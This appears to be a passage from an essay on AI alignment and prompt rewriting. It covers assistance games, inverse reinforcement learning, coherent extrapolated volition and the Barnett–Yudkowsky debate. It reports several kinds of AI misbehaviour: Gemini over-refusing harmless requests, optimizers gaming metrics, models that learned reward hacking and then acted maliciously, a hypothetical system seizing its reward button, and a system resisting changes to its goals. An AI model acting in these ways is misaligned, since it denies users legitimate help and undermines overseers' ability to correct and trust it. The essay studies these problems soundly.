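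A language model alone did the flagging, and it flagged about one in eight of the untouched prompts, so the differences between methods are more informative than the rates themselves. The small gap in success between PrefPO and TextGrad could be due to chance.

### What Align-Pro proves

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, ask directly what objective a rewriter should have. Their answer starts from a reward *r(p, y)*, a score for output *y* as a response to the user's original prompt *p*. In practice, developers learn such a reward from many people's comparisons of outputs. Let *ρ(p′ | p)* be the probability that the rewriter turns *p* into *p′*, and let *ρ₀* be a reference rewriter that already writes sensible prompts. The best rewriter maximizes

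$$E[r(p,y)] - \lambda\, D(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0)$$

where *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the rewriter has moved from the reference, and *λ* sets the penalty for moving. If *R(p, p′)* is the average reward of the outputs that the solver writes from *p′*, the solution is

$$\rho^*(p' \mid p) = \frac{1}{Z(p)}\;\rho_0(p' \mid p)\; e^{R(p,p')/\lambda}$$

with *Z(p)* chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

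Suppose the reference rewriter is equally likely to write a prompt for a reassuring letter or a frank one, and the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. The best rewriter writes the prompt for a reassuring letter 55% of the time with *λ* = 1 and 88% of the time with *λ* = 0.1. A founder who wants frankness is worse off with the second rewriter, although it follows the reward more closely.

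The paper's main theorem compares rewriting with fine-tuning, which means adjusting the solver itself to earn more of the same reward. Let *J* be the average reward, *π_p* the solver's distribution of outputs for prompt *p*, and *π\*_p* the fine-tuned solver's. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\rho^*) \le r_{\max} E[d(\pi^*_p, \pi_p)] + r_{\max} E[d(\pi_p, \pi_{p'})] - \lambda E[D(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0)]$$

Here *r*_max is the highest possible reward, and *d* is the distance, between 0 and 1, between the output distributions of two solvers, or of one solver with two prompts. The first term is large if fine-tuning would greatly change the solver. The second is large if the reference rewriter's changes greatly alter the outputs. The third lowers the limit when the best rewriter differs from the reference.

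The theorem limits how far rewriting can fall short of fine-tuning, but it doesn't prove that rewriting can match fine-tuning. In the experiments, GPT-4 judged 100 samples in each of 12 comparisons between trained rewriters and unmodified prompts. The rewriters won 11 comparisons and tied one.

The theorem is relative to a reward that Trivedi and colleagues take as given. This reward depends only on the prompt and the output, so if two founders type the same prompt but want different letters, a given letter earns the same score for both. A rewriter could therefore match the fine-tuned solver exactly and still give one of them the wrong letter.

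### One standard for many users

A defender of automatic rewriting can accept all this and reply that the regress is harmless. A company can spend months developing a good standard, test it on thousands of people and then use it for everyone. Users don't have to specify anything, and the cost per user is tiny. People already rely on a shared standard like this when they use a spelling checker.

A standard set by a specialist works well for preferences that users share. Nearly every founder wants correct figures and readable sentences, and a specialist could define those better than most founders would. The standard is less suitable where founders differ. If 70% want results first, a standard that requires this gives the other 30% the wrong opening, and a more powerful optimizer will give them that opening more reliably.

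The company could instead adopt a standard that refers to each user, such as "write the prompt that this user would approve after seeing the result". This standard can cover every user without listing anyone's preferences, so it stops the regress. But the rewriter needs evidence about the user to apply it, which brings back the problem of missing information. The designers still have to decide what the rewriter should do when that evidence is weak, including when to interrupt the user with a question.

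### Gemini's pictures of people

Google had to make such a decision for users around the world and got it badly wrong. In February 2024, three weeks after adding image generation to its Gemini app, the company stopped the app from producing pictures of people. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* that Gemini had sometimes declined to depict white people and had put women or people of colour into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope.

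Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to avoid problems such as violent images and to show a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog, for example, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests.

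Raghavan didn't mention prompt rewriting. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributed the results to Gemini's rewriting of users' prompts. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* described a similar mechanism but noted that Google had not confirmed the instructions behind it. The episode is therefore good evidence of how a company's defaults can fail, but weaker evidence about rewriting.

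There was a reasonable case for the default. Platformer pointed out that a chatbot often doesn't know who is using it or whom they expect to see, so offering a variety makes it more likely that one picture will suit. Leaving the choice to the image model would not have been neutral either, because its training data would have influenced who appeared. Platformer quoted an account of Midjourney, another image generator, which tended to produce much the same portrait of a white person when asked for a "woman".

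The historical pictures were a different kind of mistake, because a request for German soldiers from the 1930s already implies a lot about how they should look. A more capable system could have recognized that the default didn't apply. Google had resumed generating people by August 2024, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*. But knowing more history doesn't help with the dog walker. If the user has a particular person in mind and hasn't described them, the picture will follow a default that came from Google's choices or the training data.

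### Objectives as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that gaps like these are normal in any objective people give an AI system. Designers often state the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to everything the system might do in every situation. The paper compares this function to a contract. A complete contract would set out what each party must do, and what they receive for it, in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

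The founder's prompt has gaps for the same reasons. The founder can't think of everything and may forget the confidentiality agreement. Some details aren't worth the time to write down. Others, like the right degree of frankness, are hard to put in terms that anyone could check. People also leave gaps deliberately when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. A founder who types nine words and intends to correct the draft is doing much the same, which can be a sensible way to work.

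*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models. A complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output, and nobody could write one.

Incomplete contracts still work because people fill the gaps with implied terms. Suppose a company hires someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot whose reward counts only delivered boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to consult the norms around them. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough, because if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, hardly anyone would care about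 the vase.

The comparison is now more favourable to AI than it was in 2018. Language models have learned many norms from human writing. A good one has learned, for example, that an investor letter shouldn't contain invented revenue, even if the prompt doesn't forbid it. This is a large part of why short prompts work. Norms help less when they conflict or don't cover the case, such as when deciding how much to tell investors about a temporary cash shortage.

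If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may drill pupils for the test and neglect creative thinking, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that it can be better to weaken or remove the incentive for the measurable task. Similarly, a company that can score a letter's length but not its frankness might get better letters from a loose limit than from an optimizer that puts heavy weight on length.

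### When an objective omits something

Suppose a writer has nine units of effort to divide among a letter's coverage, clarity and frankness. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first unit adds more than the second:

$$\text{true value} = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{c}, \qquad a + b + c = 9$$

Now suppose the stated objective includes only coverage and clarity, *√a + √b*.

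| Coverage | Clarity | Frankness | Stated objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | **5.20** |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | **4.24** | 4.24 |

The equal split is best for the founder, but an optimizer with the stated objective will choose the last row. Taking the first two units from frankness lowers the true value by only 0.20, but taking the last unit lowers it by 0.76.

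Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens generally in a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The stated objective rises with some of these attributes and omits at least one. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes.

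This need not be a disaster, and in the example the letter keeps most of its value. Their second theorem identifies when the loss can be as large as you like. For any level of value, however low, complete optimization ends at or below that level under two conditions:

- Changing the world without limit in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can ensure this, given some technical assumptions about how values and costs add up.
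- The minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

To see why the minimum matters, we can replace each square root with 1 − *e*^(−*s*), where *s* is the amount of the quality. This function levels off near 1 as *s* grows but falls faster and faster as *s* drops below zero. An equal split now gives a total of 2.85. If frankness can't go below zero, optimizing only the other two qualities gives 1.98. If frankness can fall to −3, which we might read as a letter that actively misleads the investors, the optimizer lowers it to −3 and puts 6 units into each of the others, for a total of −17.1.

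Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The system can leave omitted attributes unchanged. In the example, if frankness stays at 3, improving the other two can only help. This is hard because the system has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective as the results come in. This gives steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and the person revises often enough to keep up with it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their paper among several that consider limiting how hard a system optimizes. PrefPO-Minimal applied a mild limit of this sort. Fewer of its prompts were flagged for gaming, but its success rate was also lower.

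### How closely a prompt fits the theorem

Given an ordinary prompt, the solver doesn't push the stated qualities as far as they will go, as it would with the objective in the theorem. It writes the kind of letter it has learned people want, adjusted to fit the prompt. A founder who mentions only revenue and hiring will still get correct spelling and a polite greeting. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, these learned defaults reliably covered fewer than half of the unstated requirements. Spelling is also safe because it hardly competes with anything else in the letter.

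A prompt comes closer to the theorem when the qualities do compete. If the founder asks for a 150-word letter on revenue, hiring and the new product, every sentence about cash takes space from something the prompt mentions. The solver may leave cash out, even if it would have included a paragraph on cash in a longer letter.

Repeated optimization brings the prompt closer to what the metric rewards. Suppose a firm that sells investor-letter software runs an optimizer for hundreds of rounds, with a metric that rewards coverage and brevity. The solver's habit of being candid about problems might survive the first few rounds, since the metric doesn't penalize it directly. But any revision that replaces a candid sentence with another figure will score higher, so the optimizer will keep it. The firm could add candour to the metric, but it would then have to decide how much candour its customers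 want.

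## Whether an AI system can work out what people want

The firm could try to avoid that decision by not stating an objective. It would let a capable system watch founders write and edit their letters, work out what they care about, and help them get it. Nobody would have to list the attributes that matter and risk leaving one out. Researchers had this hope for robots long before anyone used a language model to rewrite prompts.

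### Inferring wants from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a system learns behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented three methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), all of which assume that the behaviour is optimal.

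Let the policy *π* be a rule that picks an action *π(s)* in each situation *s*. Let *Q_R(s, a)* be the total reward that someone can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy afterwards, if their reward function is *R*. The policy is optimal for *R* when

$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Many reward functions meet this condition. If a founder always opens with the results, a reward for doing so fits, but so does a reward of zero for everything, because both sides of the condition are then zero. Ng and Russell therefore needed further criteria to choose among the reward functions that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a useful reward function should clearly separate desired from undesired behaviour, so Ng and Russell favoured rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives.

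Later methods allow for human mistakes by assuming that people choose better actions more often, with the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. This works for occasional mistakes but not for ones people make regularly. Suppose the founder predicts every quarter that the new product is a month away, and is always wrong. A method that allows only for random errors would tend to infer that the founder likes making false promises.

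### The same behaviour with opposite wants

It seems natural to infer a person's wants and their typical mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle both. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and so contains all the person's skills and biases. A planner and a reward fit the person if

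$$p(R) = \pi$$

They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Suppose the founder has two options whenever the company loses a customer, to mention it or leave it out, and always mentions it. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description of the founder | How the planner chooses | Reward for mentioning | Reward for leaving out |
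|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 |
| No goals | Always mentions the customer | 0 | 0 |

An assistant should mention the customer for the rational founder and leave the customer out for the anti-rational one. If it can't tell which founder it is working for, it could lose 2 points with either choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average with either founder, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. In the general version of this result, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some reward function makes a system's loss at least half the worst possible loss, whatever the system does.

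Opposite wants can lead to the same sensible behaviour. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so sure of himself.

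We could learn more by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, though we would be relying on assumptions about how people behave. We could also examine how she reached her decision. If she calculated the odds from the cards, that would suggest she wants the money. But we would first have to work out which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

### Why simplicity does not help

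When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

1. A short program can apply any planner to its reward and produce the person's behaviour. A planner and reward that fit therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
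2. Another short program can turn the behaviour into a description of someone with no goals, by making the planner produce that behaviour whatever the reward. This description is therefore about as simple as any that fits.
3. A realistic description must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, so it is probably longer.
4. Anyone with a realistic description can reverse the reward and have the planner reverse it back. This adds very little length, so the opposite wants are about as simple as the true ones.

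The third step is a plausible conjecture. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A realistic description would have to specify how strongly this affects each person and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true description was very short.

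### Assumptions that narrow the field

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

Even a modest assumption can help a great deal. Suppose an assistant starts with even odds on whether the founder prefers to mention lost customers. It assumes that people choose the option they prefer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. If the founder mentions a lost customer in three letters out of three, the probability that they prefer to do so becomes

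$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 98\%$$

If the assistant assumed that people choose what they prefer only 20% of the time, the same three letters would lead to a probability of 2%. At 50%, it would learn nothing. More letters couldn't show which assumption is right, because a founder who prefers mentioning and is right 80% of the time behaves exactly like one who prefers omission and is right 20% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that the designers have to build in an assumption. Inference isn't hopeless, though, because the assumption that people mostly choose what they want is fairly uncontroversial and can rule out the strangest answers.

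The assistant still has to make assumptions if it asks the founder, because giving an answer is also behaviour. For example, it has to assume that a founder who says "yes" usually means it.

Language models give designers a practical way to supply many such assumptions at once. Human writing is full of people explaining what others want and where they went wrong, and a model trained on it learns to make similar judgements. If a founder named a customer because they forgot a confidentiality agreement, a good model would treat that as a mistake rather than as evidence that the founder wanted to break the agreement. Developers are still choosing to have the model interpret people roughly as people interpret each other, but few users would object to that choice.

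Human interpreters sometimes disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a decision puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A model could learn all of these views and still be unable to determine whether a particular founder's optimism is a bias or a deliberate sales tactic.

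### Assistance games

An AI system shouldn't simply copy a person's wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that coffee is desirable. The robot should want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee itself. Watching is also a slow way to learn, because someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

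They therefore model the situation as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a number or list of numbers *θ* that represents what the human cares about. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance selects *θ* from a probability distribution called the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees *θ*.
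2. At each step, both players act and see what the other did.
3. The robot treats the human's action *a* in situation *s* as evidence about *θ*. If *b(θ)* is its current belief and *π_H* is its model of how the human chooses actions, its new belief is

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$$

4. The robot chooses actions that lead to the highest expected reward under its beliefs, including rewards from what it may learn later.

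In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose every value of *θ* is equally likely beforehand, and the true value for this human is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected this would conclude only that *θ* is above 0.5 and probably around 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this human. But the human could make one of each instead. That would be worth 0.04 less, but the robot could infer from it that the two are worth nearly the same. The robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50.

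The human does best by teaching the robot. A founder teaches by adding "we always tell investors bad news early", which takes a few seconds and could improve every later letter. A robot can also ask a question when the answer would be useful enough to justify asking. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games. This let them study larger games, where the human again taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching. Their method also allows for humans who aren't fully rational.

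### What the designer still has to specify

An assistance game spares the designer from stating *θ*, but the designer still has to provide the prior and the model of the human.

The prior determines which wants the system can discover. Suppose it covers only how the founder weighs results against problems, but this founder mainly worries that the staff will read the letter. That want is missing from the list of possible objectives, so its probability is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it. A language model could make the list far longer than any designer could, since it could include almost anything people have written about wanting. The probabilities the model assigned would still matter when there was little evidence about this founder.

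A robot interprets a human's actions using its model of that human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how the robot updates its beliefs depends on the human's whole policy as well as the action it observes. Making one paperclip and one staple signals that the human values them almost equally only if someone with a strong preference would have done something else. If the robot thinks this human always makes one of each out of habit, it will learn nothing from the action.

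A system with a wrong model of the human can be confident in false conclusions, and acting on them can make matters worse. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then treats their purchases as evidence that they like the product. A rewriter could make the same mistake if it treated the founder's approval of its first draft as proof that it had guessed correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that a system that models people as irrational has a reason to take decisions away from them, because its model predicts that it will serve their supposed preferences better than they do.

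The problem is harder with several users. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that impossibility theorems about voting apply when one robot serves several people, and that people may misrepresent what they want. In the game they analyse, people first demonstrate their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then tries to maximize everyone's total reward. A person who misleads the robot has to choose worse options while pretending, which reduces the temptation to mislead. The three partners who share a prompt don't have this restraint, because they lose nothing by exaggerating in it.

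### Aiming at an idealized preference

Some proposals aim at what people would want under better conditions. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky is an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The essay explains its central idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Similarly, a founder who attached last year's accounts by mistake would want the assistant to use this year's.

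Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity. A very powerful AI system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which the estimate can become unreliable:

- **Spread:** the result is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on decisions people haven't made yet.
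- **Muddle:** the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one.
- **Distance:** the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

If the estimate of what people want is too unpredictable or contradictory, an early system should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

Under the proposal, the system would work out even the moral questions its designers can't answer, but the designers would still have to define the procedure. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, writing that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that terms such as "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. It advises against trying the idea with the first advanced AI system anyone builds.

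Different ways of idealizing someone may also give different answers. Imagine two versions of the founder who is undecided about cash. One spends a month with people who hid their companies' problems and regretted it, then a month with people whose frank letters caused a panic. The other meets them in the opposite order. Both learn the same facts, but the people they meet first may influence how they judge the rest, so one ends up favouring frankness and the other reassurance. We can't choose between the two processes by asking which one the idealized founder would prefer, because we would first have to choose which idealized founder to ask.

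Yudkowsky wrote that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, or might all lead to essentially the same one. Nobody knows how much they would converge. Both versions of the founder would almost certainly refuse to invent revenue, so they may disagree on only some decisions.

Arbital proposes that the system act where people's idealized selves would agree and leave the rest to people. If nearly everyone's idealized self would want to avoid being killed by a rogue AI but they would disagree about pizza toppings, the system should prevent the killing and let people choose their own pizza. If idealized selves, under some definition, didn't agree even about being killed, the designers should suspect the definition. This is sensible, but it relies on the designers' judgement to recognize a bad answer. Arbital warns that a project that needed a dozen attempts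 at a definition would probably end up with the first one whose flaws were hidden, rather than one without flaws.

Yudkowsky is much more cautious about everyday help. He argues that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. A rewriter that followed this rule would replace last year's accounts, but it wouldn't decide that the founder's better self wants to be frank.

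### What language models changed

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already made part of this problem easier than many people expected. His post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates three achievements that people often confuse:

- An AI system understands what people value.
- People have a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
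- An AI system is motivated to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett claims that GPT-4 showed substantial progress on the usable function. Understanding people wouldn't be enough, because a system could do that and still lie or keep quiet. But anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and usually get a reasonable answer. It also generally did what users meant. Older discussions at MIRI had used examples such as a genie that throws someone's mother out of a burning building when asked to get her out. Barnett thinks the people who used such examples should accept that specifying human values has turned out to be easier than they suggested. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

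Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people want. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something equally complex into the system's own preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the system's predictions. A system could predict perfectly which letter the founder would approve of and still pursue something else.

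Barnett answered that he had not made this claim. He argued that if developers have a function that rates outcomes well, they only need to make a system care about that function, and pointing to it is simple even though its contents are complex. Yudkowsky objected in 2024 that the function must physically exist somewhere. If it took the form of a person pressing a button, a capable system might seize the button or drug the person. Barnett was more optimistic, arguing that judging a result is usually easier than producing it and that people can use other AI tools to help supervise.

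Barnett's function is a real achievement, and it explains why a modern assistant doesn't need a rule against throwing people out of buildings. But it rates outcomes by ordinary human judgement, so it doesn't show whether this founder wants to name the customer. Yudkowsky is also right that predicting what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it. In a mild example, the reasoning models identified that a dog's weight was missing and still recommended a dose. Better training rewards reduced similar failures, though, which gives some support to Barnett's optimism.

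Later writing focuses more on how well training directs models. The 2026 essay *alignment is proven tractable* argues that people can now convey their intent to a computer, which was impossible ten years earlier. It cites OpenAI's InstructGPT, a small model trained with human feedback, whose outputs people preferred to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. Intelligence alone had not made GPT-3 good at doing what users wanted. The essay also argues that models trained on human writing tend to acquire human-like values, which gives developers a far better starting point than a random objective would.

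The same essay says that the problem is not solved. Developers still have to choose good values, prevent later changes from erasing them, and make sure they hold up in unfamiliar situations. One experiment it cites illustrates the last difficulty. Models that learned to exploit loopholes in their training tasks later behaved maliciously on other tasks, but not if the developers had told them that exploiting loopholes was acceptable. The models cheated in both cases, but what they learned depended on how the instructions framed the cheating. Good behaviour in training can be just as ambiguous, since a model may have learned to help people or only to produce what its graders like.

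Yudkowsky and Nate Soares remain pessimistic. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system could have several human-like drives and still not care about people. For instance, a superintelligence might preserve humanity in an edited form that it found more agreeable. The argument is about systems far more powerful than today's, so the good behaviour of current assistants can't refute it. The argument also doesn't show that human-like training must fail.

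### Correcting a prompt and correcting an objective

A prompt rewriter faces a small version of the same problem. Its defaults act as a prior, since they reflect what founders usually want. It also needs a model of the founder to tell whether one who doesn't mention cash is indifferent to it, is undecided or forgot. Like the systems in Yudkowsky's argument, it may correctly infer what the founder wants and still act on something else, such as a metric that rewards brevity.

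The rewriter has an easier job in most other respects. It works on one letter at a time, for a solver that has already learned to be roughly helpful. The founder can read the letter and add a sentence to the prompt if something is wrong. An objective that developers train into a model affects every user and every task, including tasks that nobody tested. Developers can retrain today's models, and often do, but retraining takes much more work than editing a prompt and can change other behaviour. *alignment is proven tractable* also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 warning that an advanced system would generally resist attempts to change its final goals.

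A system that is uncertain about what people want has less reason to resist correction, because it can treat a correction as evidence. But how quickly it responds depends on how sure it was to begin with and how reliable it assumes people's corrections are. Suppose a system is 99.9% sure that the founder wants a reassuring letter, and it assumes that the founder's corrections are right 80% of the time. Its odds start at 999 to 1, and each request for a franker letter divides them by four. After one correction it is still 99.6% sure, and it needs five corrections to change its best guess. If its designers had assumed that corrections are right 99% of the time, it would need two. An ordinary assistant that treats the request as an instruction would write a franker letter after the first request.
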